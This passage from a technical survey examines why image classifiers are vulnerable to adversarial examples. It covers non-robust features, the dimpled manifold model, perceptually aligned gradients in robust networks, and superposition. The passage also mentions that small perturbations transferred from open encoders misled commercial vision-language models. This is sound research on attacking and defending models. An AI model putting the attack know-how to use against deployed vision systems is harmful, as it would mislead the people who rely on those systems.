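A different objection is that the second network did learn something, but didn't need the perturbations to do so. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. Wallace then used it to label the training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unmodified photographs with the incorrect labels still reached 49.7% accuracy on ordinary test images.

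In another experiment, Wallace used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled an 8. A network trained only on these pictures and labels correctly classified 91.04% of real handwritten digits. Wallace describes both experiments, and the relabelling experiment, as distillation, in which one model learns another's behaviour by training on its outputs.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that the second network had to be recovering features, as they had hypothesized, and not simply the first network's weights, because their experiments worked across different architectures. For example, a half-trained network might call a horse on grass a frog because it associates green with frogs, and a new network could learn that association from the mistake. They added that labels consistent with the first network are not enough for distillation, since training on Nakkiran's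 images, which also had such labels, did not pass on the first network's ability to classify photographs.

This reply explains Wallace's results well, but green grass is a visible feature and probably a robust one, so learning from wrong labels is not in itself evidence of non-robust features. The fixed-target design provides that evidence.

Later theory describes when a second network will agree with the first. The earlier analysis by Kumano and colleagues required nearly orthogonal training images. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, drop this requirement and allow any data. They study networks with a single hidden layer so wide that the weights hardly change during training. With the simplest loss and a training time of $T$, the perturbation for image $x_n$ is parallel to

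$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\,\Phi(x_n,x_k)\,x_k + \xi_n ,$$

where, for standard hidden units, $\Phi(x_n,x_k)$ is the probability that a unit with random weights is active for both images. The sum is again a blend of all $N$ training images, but images similar to $x_n$ now count for more. The sum can grow with the training time and the square root of the number of pixel values, while the remainder $\xi_n$ stays roughly constant in size.

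They prove that a second network trained only on such perturbations gives an input the same label as the first network if simplified versions of the two networks agree on the input and both place it far enough from their decision boundaries. The number of hidden units required grows with the square of the number of pixel values, which is about nine million for CIFAR-10. However, roughly 100 units were enough in their experiments on high-dimensional Gaussian data.

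The theorem does not require the first network to be right, so it supports Wallace's view as much as that of Ilyas and colleagues. In a small example by Wallace, a network learned random labels for 32 points in a plane. A second network, trained on the first network's adversarial examples, gave 23 of the 32 points their original labels. A second network can therefore recover much of the first network's behaviour on its training points without learning useful features. It does need useful features to classify new photographs correctly, but the theorem does not show whether those features are robust.

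### The dimpled manifold reading

Shamir and colleagues explain the relabelling result geometrically. They reduce the fixed-target experiment to two classes, cats and guacamole, and place all the original photographs at height 0 on the manifold. The first network classifies everything above its boundary as "cat". The table shows the positions at each stage of the experiment, where ε is the small distance from each photograph to the boundary.

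| | Cat photographs | Guacamole photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First network's boundary | −ε | +ε |
| Height after the attack | −2ε | +2ε |
| New label | guacamole | cat |
| Second network's boundary | −ε | +ε |

During the second network's training, the boundary first moves close to the displaced images. It then bends back by ε so that each image is on the side of its new label. The boundary ends up almost where the first network's was, and the original photographs, at height 0, get their correct labels.

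This explanation depends on the boundary staying close to the displaced images. A flat boundary at height 0 would separate the two groups just as well, without any dimples, but the original photographs would then lie on it and the network would classify them no better than chance. Shamir and colleagues illustrate their account with a schematic drawing, which doesn't establish which boundary a network would learn.

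*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* presents its explanation as compatible with the one based on non-robust features, but the two differ on whether real photographs vary along the directions that the attack uses. In the dimpled manifold model, photographs don't vary along these directions, so a photograph's position along them carries no information about its class. In the features explanation, photographs vary slightly along these directions, and the variation helps predict the class.

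A test could separate the dimpled reading from the features reading by projecting images onto a known subspace and allowing the attack to move them only perpendicular to it. All unmodified images would then have the same value in every direction the attack can use. If a second network trained on the relabelled images still classified unmodified ones well, it could not have relied on a feature that varies among them, which would support the dimpled reading. If it failed, the features reading would look better.

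Nakkiran's experiment hints at a problem for the simplest version of the dimpled manifold model. The non-transferring attack was meant to move images only off the manifold, and the resulting images cross the first network's boundary just as ordinary adversarial examples do. Under that version of the model, a second network should be able to rebuild the boundary from these images, but it failed to. One could reply that there are thousands of directions perpendicular to the manifold and that each network forms its dimples along different ones. But that would make it harder to explain why ordinary adversarial examples transfer so well, which Shamir and colleagues name as the main open problem for their model.

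### Parts of patterns that people recognise

A useful non-robust feature could be an accident of the dataset, or it could respond to part of something people also see. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon give the texture of a dog's nose as an example of the second kind. The texture alone may look meaningless and be easy to disturb, but it is part of the larger pattern of a dog. They call such features entangled with robust ones, and these features are more than artefacts in the sense that they respond to the same underlying patterns as robust features.

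To test for entanglement, they trained networks on relabelled adversarial examples, which should make the networks rely on non-robust features. They then tested the networks on robustified images, in which only robust features should be informative. If the two kinds of feature responded to unrelated patterns, the networks should do no better than chance.

On robustified CIFAR-10 images, networks trained with random targets scored 21.4% to 23.4%, compared with 10% for guessing. Networks trained with fixed targets, which control for leakage, scored 11.1% to 14.3%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, networks scored 24.3% to 31.4% with random targets and 21.8% to 24.4% with fixed targets. Any reliance on visible features should push the fixed-target networks below chance, so scoring even slightly above chance is some evidence of entanglement. The larger ImageNet margin is harder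 to interpret, because the stated chance level of about 11% assumes that the nine classes are equally common.

The test also assumes that robustified images contain no separate non-robust features, which Crawford and colleagues dispute. They trained an ordinary network on robustified CIFAR-10 images and found a robust accuracy of only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks also changed the outputs of other networks trained on the same images, which suggests that the networks had again learned shared non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues propose a form of entanglement as the explanation. If robust features are partly built from non-robust ones, no filter can remove the non-robust features and keep the robust ones.

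Entanglement may also explain why slightly robust networks produce the most transferable adversarial examples. Springer and colleagues tested an ordinary network on images filtered through other networks. It scored 58.3% when the filter was an ordinary network, 79.9% when the filter was slightly robust, and 56.3% when it was highly robust. Separately trained networks therefore seem to share slightly robust features more than fragile or very robust ones.

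### Usefulness to other learning methods

Li, Wang and colleagues set a different standard in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, counting a feature as truly useful only if several learning methods can all use it. Besides ordinary supervised training, they tried three methods that learn without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent altered copies of the same image similarly. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise.

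They made robust and non-robust versions of each training set by matching activations, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and trained a network on each version with each method. A linear classifier then had to identify ordinary test images from the network's internal representation. If $U_T(g)$ is its accuracy when method $T$ learns only from feature set $g$, and $U_T$ its accuracy when the method learns from the original images, the overall score is

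$$\min_T \frac{U_T(g)}{U_T} .$$

On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. On a reduced version of ImageNet, robust features scored 0.672 and non-robust features 0.134, although non-robust features reached 0.645 with supervised training alone. Adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between learning methods, even with the same architecture.

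The results show that these non-robust features are specialised, but not that they are absent from real photographs, since supervised networks trained on them still worked on ordinary images. The other methods may also do little to make networks learn faint patterns. Contrastive learning crops images and changes their colours, which could destroy such patterns, while training a network to fill in patches or remove noise mostly rewards it for getting the visible content right. Extracting the features from a supervised network might have favoured supervised learning, but Li and colleagues found that features extracted from networks trained with the other methods did not transfer either.

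They also questioned the robust features. Supervised networks trained on robustified images kept 18.93% accuracy under AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported. Under an L-infinity budget of 4/255, which allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 0.87, a supervised network kept 12.37%, while one trained with contrastive learning kept only 0.23%. Training on robustified images can therefore make supervised networks somewhat more robust, but the benefit depends on the learning method.

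### Sorting individual adversarial examples

Crawford and colleagues tried to determine, for each adversarial example, whether it alters features of the data. They call examples that do not "adversarial bugs". For each attacked network, they trained four others with the same architecture and procedure but different random starting weights, and averaged their outputs. If the perturbation changes features that networks generally learn from the data, this average should change as well. Their measure for an image $x$ of class $y$ and its adversarial version $x'$ with target $t$ is

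$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\bar f(x),\, \bar f(x')\big)}{\rho_{y,t}} ,$$

where $\bar f$ is the average output, $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of class probabilities, and $\rho_{y,t}$ is the average distance between unmodified images of the two classes. A value of 1 means that the other networks distinguish the two versions as strongly as they would real images of those classes. A value near 0 means that they hardly notice the perturbation.

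The table shows the share of successful adversarial examples with a value below 0.10. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. The third row covers sharpness-aware minimization, a training method.

| Network | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | – | – | 42.8% | 36.6% | 24.5% | 3.5% |
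| CIFAR-10, sharpness-aware | 27.8% | 16.2% | 3.8% | 0.2% | – | – |
| SVHN, ordinary | – | 34.7% | 21.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | – |

For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of successful attacks at the smallest budget, 1/255, were bugs, but almost none were at the usual budget of 8/255. The shares depend on the cut-off, and lowering it from 0.10 to 0.01 reduces the share at 1/255 to 23.1%. Crawford and colleagues expect the two kinds of attack to form a continuum.

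The shares, including the 0.2% at 8/255, describe what a standard attack tends to find, not how common bugs are within a given budget. In 98.6% of attempts with the same 8/255 budget, Nakkiran found adversarial examples that almost never transferred. A standard attack keeps raising the target class's score after the label has changed, and with a large enough budget it apparently follows directions that other networks share.

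The measure is also limited because its four comparison networks have the same architecture as the attacked network, so it would count a flaw common to that architecture as a feature of the data. Retraining on the examples is a more direct test, and in the clearest cases it agrees with the measure. Another check applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes from the networks' training to the examples. After these changes, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label. Of the non-transferring examples, 3.9% kept it and 85.7% went back to their original class.

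The best evidence for two separate weaknesses is that Crawford and colleagues reduced one while leaving the other largely unchanged. They used sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network so that small changes to its weights barely raise its loss. This raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1% and greatly reduced the share of bugs. But the average L2 perturbation needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

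Ordinary attacks at the usual budget thus mostly produce examples that carry information about the data, while examples that barely cross the decision boundary, or that are designed not to transfer, often reflect one network's quirks. Both kinds show a mismatch between the network's perceptual manifold and the images people accept. In principle, a quirk can be removed without making the network less accurate on photographs, whereas removing a shared feature may reduce its accuracy.

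## Why robust classifiers have gradients people can read

Adversarial training makes a network much less sensitive to the fragile patterns that ordinary networks share. It also has a side effect on the input gradient. Displayed as a picture, an ordinary network's gradient looks like static, while a robust network's gradient outlines the object in the photograph. Researchers call gradients like the robust network's perceptually aligned, and many take them as a sign that robust networks rely on features closer to the ones people use.

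### Pictures made by following the gradient

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues gave the first detailed report in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). They showed gradients for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, only scaled and clipped. They then followed the gradient from a test image far beyond the perturbation budget used in training. The result looked like a noisy copy of the original when the network was ordinary, but often looked like a member of another class when the network was robust. In the robust case, blends of the original and the result also looked like plausible intermediate pictures.

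Their explanation was that adversarial training makes a network insensitive to small changes that people also ignore, so it has to rely on larger ones. But this covers only changes within the size limit used in training, which for CIFAR-10 was an L2 length of about 0.3. It doesn't explain why much larger changes, which training didn't include, should also make sense to people.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues found the same difference in the last hidden layer. They changed one image until its activations matched those of a second image, the procedure that Ilyas and colleagues used to build their robustified training set. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the changed image still looked like the first one, so two pictures that looked nothing alike had nearly the same activations. In a robust ResNet-50, the changed image came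 to resemble the second one, even when they started from noise or when the second image belonged to a class absent from the training data. Changing an image to raise a single activation in the robust network also added recognisable details, such as stripes.

A robust classifier can generate images. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) drew a blurry starting image from a normal distribution fitted to the photographs of a class, then changed it along the gradient to raise the class's score. On ImageNet, their pictures had an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN. This score is higher when a separate network classifies the pictures confidently. Their pictures did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, with 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. This distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is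 better.

Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which transfer to the network that computes the Inception Score. The Fréchet Inception Distance is therefore a better guide to quality. The classifier used to make the pictures was only 45% accurate, so a classifier doesn't have to be good to produce vivid images of a class. Such images can also reveal that a network has learned the wrong thing. Following the gradient of one robust classifier, trained to tell horses from zebras, did not meaningfully change one animal into the other, because the classifier had relied on backgrounds.

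The effect does not depend on adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, used randomized smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[f(x+u)] .$$

Researchers trained an ImageNet network on noisy images, then changed images by following its smoothed gradient toward a target class for an L2 distance of 40, or a typical change of a tenth of the brightness range per pixel value. The results resembled the target class, but many were incoherent, such as a solar dish made of several overlapping dishes. Following the gradient tended to scatter features of the class across the picture when there was little noise, and to produce a single object when there was more.

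*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used the gradients of a robust classifier to steer a diffusion model and got better images than with an ordinary classifier. Readable gradients may also be a privacy risk. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studied attacks that reconstruct training data from a model and found that the gradients of more robust models generally showed more recognisable structure.

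### When a gradient lies on the manifold

*MAGIC* (2022) describes two early explanations. One is that adversarial training makes a network learn higher-level features, which can be turned back into images. The other is that the training keeps gradients closer to the image manifold. Srinivas and colleagues made the manifold explanation precise by connecting it with off-manifold robustness, the second sense of learning the manifold.

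They split the gradient in the same way as a perturbation. If $P_x$ projects onto the tangent space at image $x$, then $P_x\nabla f$ is the on-manifold part of the gradient, and the gradient counts as aligned with the manifold to the degree ρ if

$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x) - P_x\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2} \leq \rho .$$

Off-manifold robustness also has a ρ, which limits how much of the output's response to random noise comes from the off-manifold part of the noise. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent for very small, normally distributed noise $u$. A small change in the input changes the output by approximately $\nabla f \cdot u$. If the entries of $u$ are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the cross terms average to zero, so

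$$\mathbb{E}\,(\nabla f \cdot u)^2 = \sigma^2\,\|\nabla f\|^2 .$$

The off-manifold part of the noise interacts only with the off-manifold part of the gradient, so it contributes $\sigma^2\|\nabla f - P_x\nabla f\|^2$. Dividing one contribution by the other cancels $\sigma^2$ and leaves the alignment ratio. For larger noise, the result also depends on the manifold's curvature.

In the toy world of grey pictures, classifier A's gradient points exactly along the line of pictures, so its ρ is 0. Classifier B's gradient has an on-manifold part of length 1 and 3,071 off-manifold entries of 0.1, which gives a ρ of 30.71/31.71, or about 0.97.

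The equivalence follows from geometry alone and holds for any smooth function. To explain readable gradients, one also has to show that gradients on the manifold look meaningful and that robust training produces such gradients.

### The best possible classifier

Srinivas and colleagues study what makes gradients meaningful by starting with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which uses the exact distribution of every class. They distinguish the data manifold from a smaller *signal manifold*. In a photograph of a bird, the bird indicates the class, while the background may be a distractor that varies in the same way for every class. Formally, the signal is the smallest set of pixels that leaves the remaining pixels statistically independent of the label.

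Their theorem is that the Bayes-optimal classifier's gradients lie on the signal manifold. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\nabla \log p(i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,\nabla \log p(x \mid j) .$$

Each gradient on the right is tangent to the data manifold, so their combination is too. The distractor adds the same vector $d$ to every class's gradient. Since the class probabilities sum to 1, its contribution is $d - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,d = 0$, and only the signal remains. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that gradients look meaningful if and only if they lie on the signal manifold.

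This separation is not always possible. MNIST digits have no distractor, and in a dataset with many varied classes, the background often helps identify the class.

A harder problem is the assumption that each class's gradient is tangent to the manifold. Real photographs vary a little in every direction, and even a tiny variation can distinguish the classes. In the example with a visible value and a faint one, the most accurate classifier weighted them 1 and 40, so more than 99.9% of its gradient's squared length was along the faint value. If the faint direction counts as off-manifold, this classifier is about as far from off-manifold robustness as possible. Counting that direction as part of the manifold lets the theorem hold, but then gradients on the manifold may look like static.

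Noise can resolve this conflict. Srinivas and colleagues use a generative model that adds noise to define the class distributions off the manifold. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both values in the example raises their variances to 1.25 and 0.2525 and changes the best weights to 0.8 and 0.40. The faint value then accounts for only 20% of the gradient's squared length. The best classifier for noisy images can therefore have a readable gradient even when the best classifier for clean images does not.

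### Why robust training favours the manifold

Common methods of robust training penalise sensitivity in all directions equally, so it isn't obvious why they should reduce off-manifold sensitivity in particular. Srinivas and colleagues explain this with a method that adds the gradient's squared length to the loss. Because the two parts of the gradient are perpendicular, the penalty splits:

$$\lambda\|\nabla f\|^2 = \lambda\|\nabla_{\text{on}} f\|^2 + \lambda\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2 .$$

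A classifier has to respond to some on-manifold changes because they turn a cat into a dog. Shrinking the on-manifold part of the gradient therefore eventually raises the classification loss, while the off-manifold part can shrink without raising it. In a linear model with a penalty on large weights, the learned weights are a weighted sum of training images. If the images lie in a flat subspace, the weights have no component outside it, and classifier B loses its extra weights.

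The argument again assumes that off-manifold directions contain no information about the class. If they do contain some, as with the faint value, reducing sensitivity to them also lowers accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous theory of why robust training has this effect and rely mainly on experiments.

### Three regimes of robustness

Researchers trained CIFAR-10 networks with several methods, including gradient penalties, randomized smoothing and adversarial training, each at many strengths. An autoencoder with a 128-number code supplied a tangent plane for each image. The researchers then added random noise of a fixed length to each image, either within the plane or perpendicular to it, and measured how much the network's output changed.

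Readability is hard to measure, so they compared each gradient with a diffusion model's estimate of the score, the direction towards more probable images. They measured the similarity with LPIPS, which compares two pictures through their activations in an AlexNet and agrees well with human judgement. The results fell into three regimes.

| Regime | Sensitivity | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
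| Weak robustness | Higher off the manifold than on it | High | Look like noise |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower off the manifold, about the same on it | Still high | Most similar to the diffusion score |
| Excessive robustness | Low in both | Falls steeply | Less similar again |

The pattern held across the training methods. Networks trained on ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels also had their most readable gradients at an intermediate strength. The decline at high strength shows that more robustness does not always make gradients more readable. It also fits the prediction that on-manifold robustness reduces accuracy.

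One test of the signal manifold idea added the letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit as a distractor. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

In the CIFAR-10 measurements, gradients shift towards the manifold but do not necessarily lie on it. The estimated plane has 128 dimensions, and the other 2,944 dimensions, 23 times as many, are off it. A network that is equally sensitive in every direction therefore has about 96% of its gradient's squared length off the plane. For half of it to lie on the plane, the output would have to change $\sqrt{23} \approx 4.8$ times as much for a step along the manifold as for a step of the same length off it. So a network can be less sensitive off the manifold than along it and still have most of its gradient's squared length off the plane.

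The comparison with diffusion scores also favours readable pictures by design. Srinivas and colleagues had no Bayes-optimal classifier, so they used the score as a substitute and chose the noise level at which it looked best. They chose that level before comparing the score with any classifier, so they did not tune it to the result. But the comparison shows that robust gradients resemble the structure of moderately noisy photographs, and the best classifier for clean photographs could still have different gradients.

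### Dropped features or deeper dimples

Ilyas and colleagues use their theory of non-robust features to explain readable gradients. They prove that, for two normally distributed classes, training against L2 perturbations can bring the gradient closer to the line between the class means. In the two-value example, the angle between the gradient and this line falls from 83° for the most accurate classifier to 56° for the robust one. The theorem is about the largest angle over all possible means, which falls from about 84° to 64°.

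In this precise sense, the gradient points towards the other class. But the line between two class averages is a poor guide to what looks meaningful in photographs, since the average of many cat pictures is a blur. The theorem also applies only to classifiers with a flat boundary, whose gradient points the same way at every image.

Shamir and colleagues think that adversarial training changes the decision boundary mainly by deepening its dimples. If a photograph was originally a distance ε from the boundary, the dimple has to deepen by about 2ε to put the adversarial examples on the correct side. This increases the distance to the boundary off the manifold but hardly changes the distance along it.

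This changes the direction of the gradient. Suppose the boundary is six times as far away along the manifold as perpendicular to it, which is roughly what Shamir and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. If the output is close to linear, the on-manifold part of the gradient is then a sixth as long as the off-manifold part. Tripling the perpendicular distance would raise that ratio to a half, so the perturbation would show more of the target class. Deeper dimples also need sharper bends, which could explain why robust networks are harder to train and less accurate.

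Both accounts fit Srinivas and colleagues' finding that off-manifold sensitivity fell first while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. Deeper dimples would produce this pattern, and so would dropping fragile features, since robust training in the two-value example reduces the weight on the faint value far more than the weight on the visible one. The accounts differ on whether the network discards information about the class.

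The relabelling experiments slightly favour the features account. With fixed targets, a new network learned far less about the true classes from a robust network's perturbations than from an ordinary network's, as one would expect if the robust network had dropped the fragile features. A defender of the dimpled account could reply that perturbations of the same length were too short to cross the robust network's deeper dimples, so the new network could not learn from them where the boundary was.

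### Training for readable gradients

If readable gradients are only a by-product of robustness, producing them by other means should not make a network robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by adding a term to the ordinary loss:

$$L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \sum_{t} \Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\, g(x,t)\big)\Big] .$$

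The sum runs over all classes $t$, and the extra term is smallest when the gradient of each class's score points in the same direction as a chosen target gradient $g(x,t)$. Training uses no perturbed images. In the simplest versions, the target gradient points from the image towards one arbitrary picture of class $t$, or towards the average picture of that class. Another version uses a diffusion model's score for class $t$ minus its score without a class. By Bayes' theorem, this difference is the gradient of the class's log-probability given a noisy image.

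The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, attacked with AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | L2, 0.5 | L-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients towards one picture per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
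| Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

A larger λ made the gradients more readable and the network more robust. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, diffusion gradients gave 65.96% accuracy under L2 attack, compared with about 46% for adversarial training. They also did better than adversarial training with a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Adding the extra term to an existing adversarial training method raised its L2 robustness from 57.41% to 62.66%.

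The link therefore runs in both directions, but readability itself may not cause the robustness. In the version with one arbitrary picture per class, the target gradients point from $x$ to a fixed picture $r_t$, which is the gradient of $-\tfrac12\|x-r_t\|^2$. A classifier with these scores would choose the nearest of ten fixed pictures, and its boundaries would be flat even if the pictures were meaningless patterns. The extra term may therefore work by pushing the network towards a smoother function. The diffusion model learned from noisy images, so its gradients may pass on some of the robustness that noise training provides. A useful control would be target gradients that are just as smooth but that people cannot read.

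### Images that only the network treats as the same

The 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* noted that claims about robust networks and human vision rested mostly on visualisations. A picture of a gradient shows which changes to an image affect the network's output, but little about which changes don't. Visualisations can therefore miss cases where a network fails to respond to changes that people notice.

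Classifier A is an extreme case. Its gradient lies exactly on the manifold, but its score depends only on the first value, so static can get the same score as one of its own pictures.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this side of human likeness directly. They started from white noise and changed it until it produced nearly the same activations as a photograph at one stage of a network, and so at every later stage. The resulting image is called a *metamer*. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than is typical for random pairs of images, and if the network gave it the same label as the photograph. About 20 people in each experiment then sorted the metamers into 16 categories.

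For ten ordinary vision networks, people recognised metamers from the early stages but performed close to chance on those from the final stages, many of which looked like noise. Networks that learned without labels gave similar results. Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise. This suggests that each network ignores some differences between images that the task does not require it to ignore, and that these differences vary from network to network.

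Adversarial training made late-stage metamers significantly more recognisable, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Smoothing the metamers of an ordinary network also helped, but less. People still recognised the late-stage metamers of robust networks less well than natural images, and because they chose from 16 options, they could score above chance even on badly distorted pictures. Feather and colleagues show that images like the convincing ones Engstrom and colleagues recovered can still fail a test with human participants.

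More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but most of it came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, yet one's metamers were much more recognisable than the other's. Reznik and colleagues likewise found that, among robust networks, robust accuracy had no significant link with agreement with people.

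The perceptual manifolds of robust networks have far fewer measured dimensions than those of ordinary networks. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions in which samples from these manifolds vary with the directions that explain 90% of the variance in natural images. The overlap was no greater than chance for ordinary networks and only slightly greater for the most robust ones.

This is compatible with readable gradients because the two studies tested different kinds of input. Srinivas and colleagues examined gradients at photographs, where training had shaped the network's behaviour. Salvatore and colleagues started their samples from static, outside the region that training had shaped. A robust network can have readable gradients near photographs and still accept unrecognisable images far from them.

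### Robust accuracy and its cost

RobustBench, a public benchmark, ranks robust networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists three of its CIFAR-10 results for perturbations of up to 8/255. A network from 2021 reaches 66.1%, and two from 2023 reach 70.7% and 71.1%. The best adversarially trained network in Bunzel's 2026 collection reaches 75.28%, but it is about six points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary classifier. Some methods that clean the image before classifying it have scored higher under attack.

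Tsipras and colleagues argued that some loss of ordinary accuracy may be unavoidable. In their model, one visible feature matches the label with probability $p$, and each of $d$ faint features is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of η or −η, depending on the class. With $d = 3{,}072$ and η = 0.054, the average of the faint features identifies the class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every value by 2η, or about 0.11, reverses their means and makes this average wrong almost every time. They prove that any classifier with an accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

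$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

If the visible feature is right 95% of the time, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. Stutz and colleagues object that such an attack can change the true class, so the theorem applies to photographs only to the extent that they contain fragile features that people ignore. Adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy when the full training sets were used, but sometimes improved it when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST.

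Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are also still vulnerable. Many of them use image encoders trained without adversarial examples, and in 2025 small perturbations designed to fool openly available encoders still misled leading commercial models. Training on far more images and text has not substituted for adversarial training.

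## Interference between features that share directions

A network might learn the same features that people use and still be easy to fool because of how it stores them. Each layer represents an image as a list of activations, and many researchers think each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of those activations. If a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, some directions have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and some think it causes adversarial examples.

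### Three features in a plane

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and holds three features, "cat", "wheel" and "grass". Their directions have length 1 and are 120° apart. The next layer reads a feature by projecting the activations onto its direction. If feature $i$ has value $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, the reading for feature $j$ is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j) .$$

The sum is the interference from the other features. The cosine of 120° is −0.5, so an image containing only a cat, with value 1, gives a reading of 1 for "cat" and −0.5 for each of the other two features. Many networks set negative values to zero (called ReLU), which makes all three readings correct. But if a cat and a wheel are both present, their readings each fall to 0.5, and if all three features are present, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are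 present at once.

With more dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller. Two random directions in 400 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.05. Suppose 1,000 other features each overlap with "cat" by this amount, and an attacker shifts each one by 0.02 in whichever direction raises the "cat" reading. The reading changes by

$$1{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 = 1 ,$$

as much as if a cat had appeared. Shifts with random signs would typically change it by only 0.03. The arithmetic is the same as for a weighted sum of pixels, but here the small contributions come from features. Each of them could be a feature that people recognise.

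### The first toy models

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can produce such arrangements. Its networks were trained to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

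They then attacked the networks with perturbations up to 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

The geometry of the directions may explain this. If $M$ directions of length 1 are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps of one direction with all $M$, including itself, add up to $M/m$. For the three features in a plane, this is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. Ignoring the ReLU, an attacker with an L2 budget of ε can change a reading by $\epsilon\sqrt{M/m}$, compared with ε if the directions don't overlap. The squared error therefore grows in proportion to the number of features per dimension.

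More training data would not remove this weakness, because superposition is the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required perturbations with 80% of the input's norm. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, and noted that other theories explain them without it.

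### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. Their toy networks stored 100 features in 20 dimensions. To vary superposition, they trained 30 networks on data that differed in how often each feature was present, from 10% to 100% of the time. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dropped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

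To vary robustness instead, they trained the same kind of network on an equal mix of clean and adversarial inputs. Compared with ordinary training, this reduced the number of features per dimension and roughly halved the average overlap between features. Many of the robust networks were more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that the pattern of overlaps matters as well as the amount.

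In real networks, they could test how robustness affects superposition but not the reverse, because there is no known way to change superposition directly. They used ResNet-18 classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. To estimate superposition, they trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of directions chosen from a large dictionary. With the same number of directions, the activations of more robust networks were easier to rebuild.

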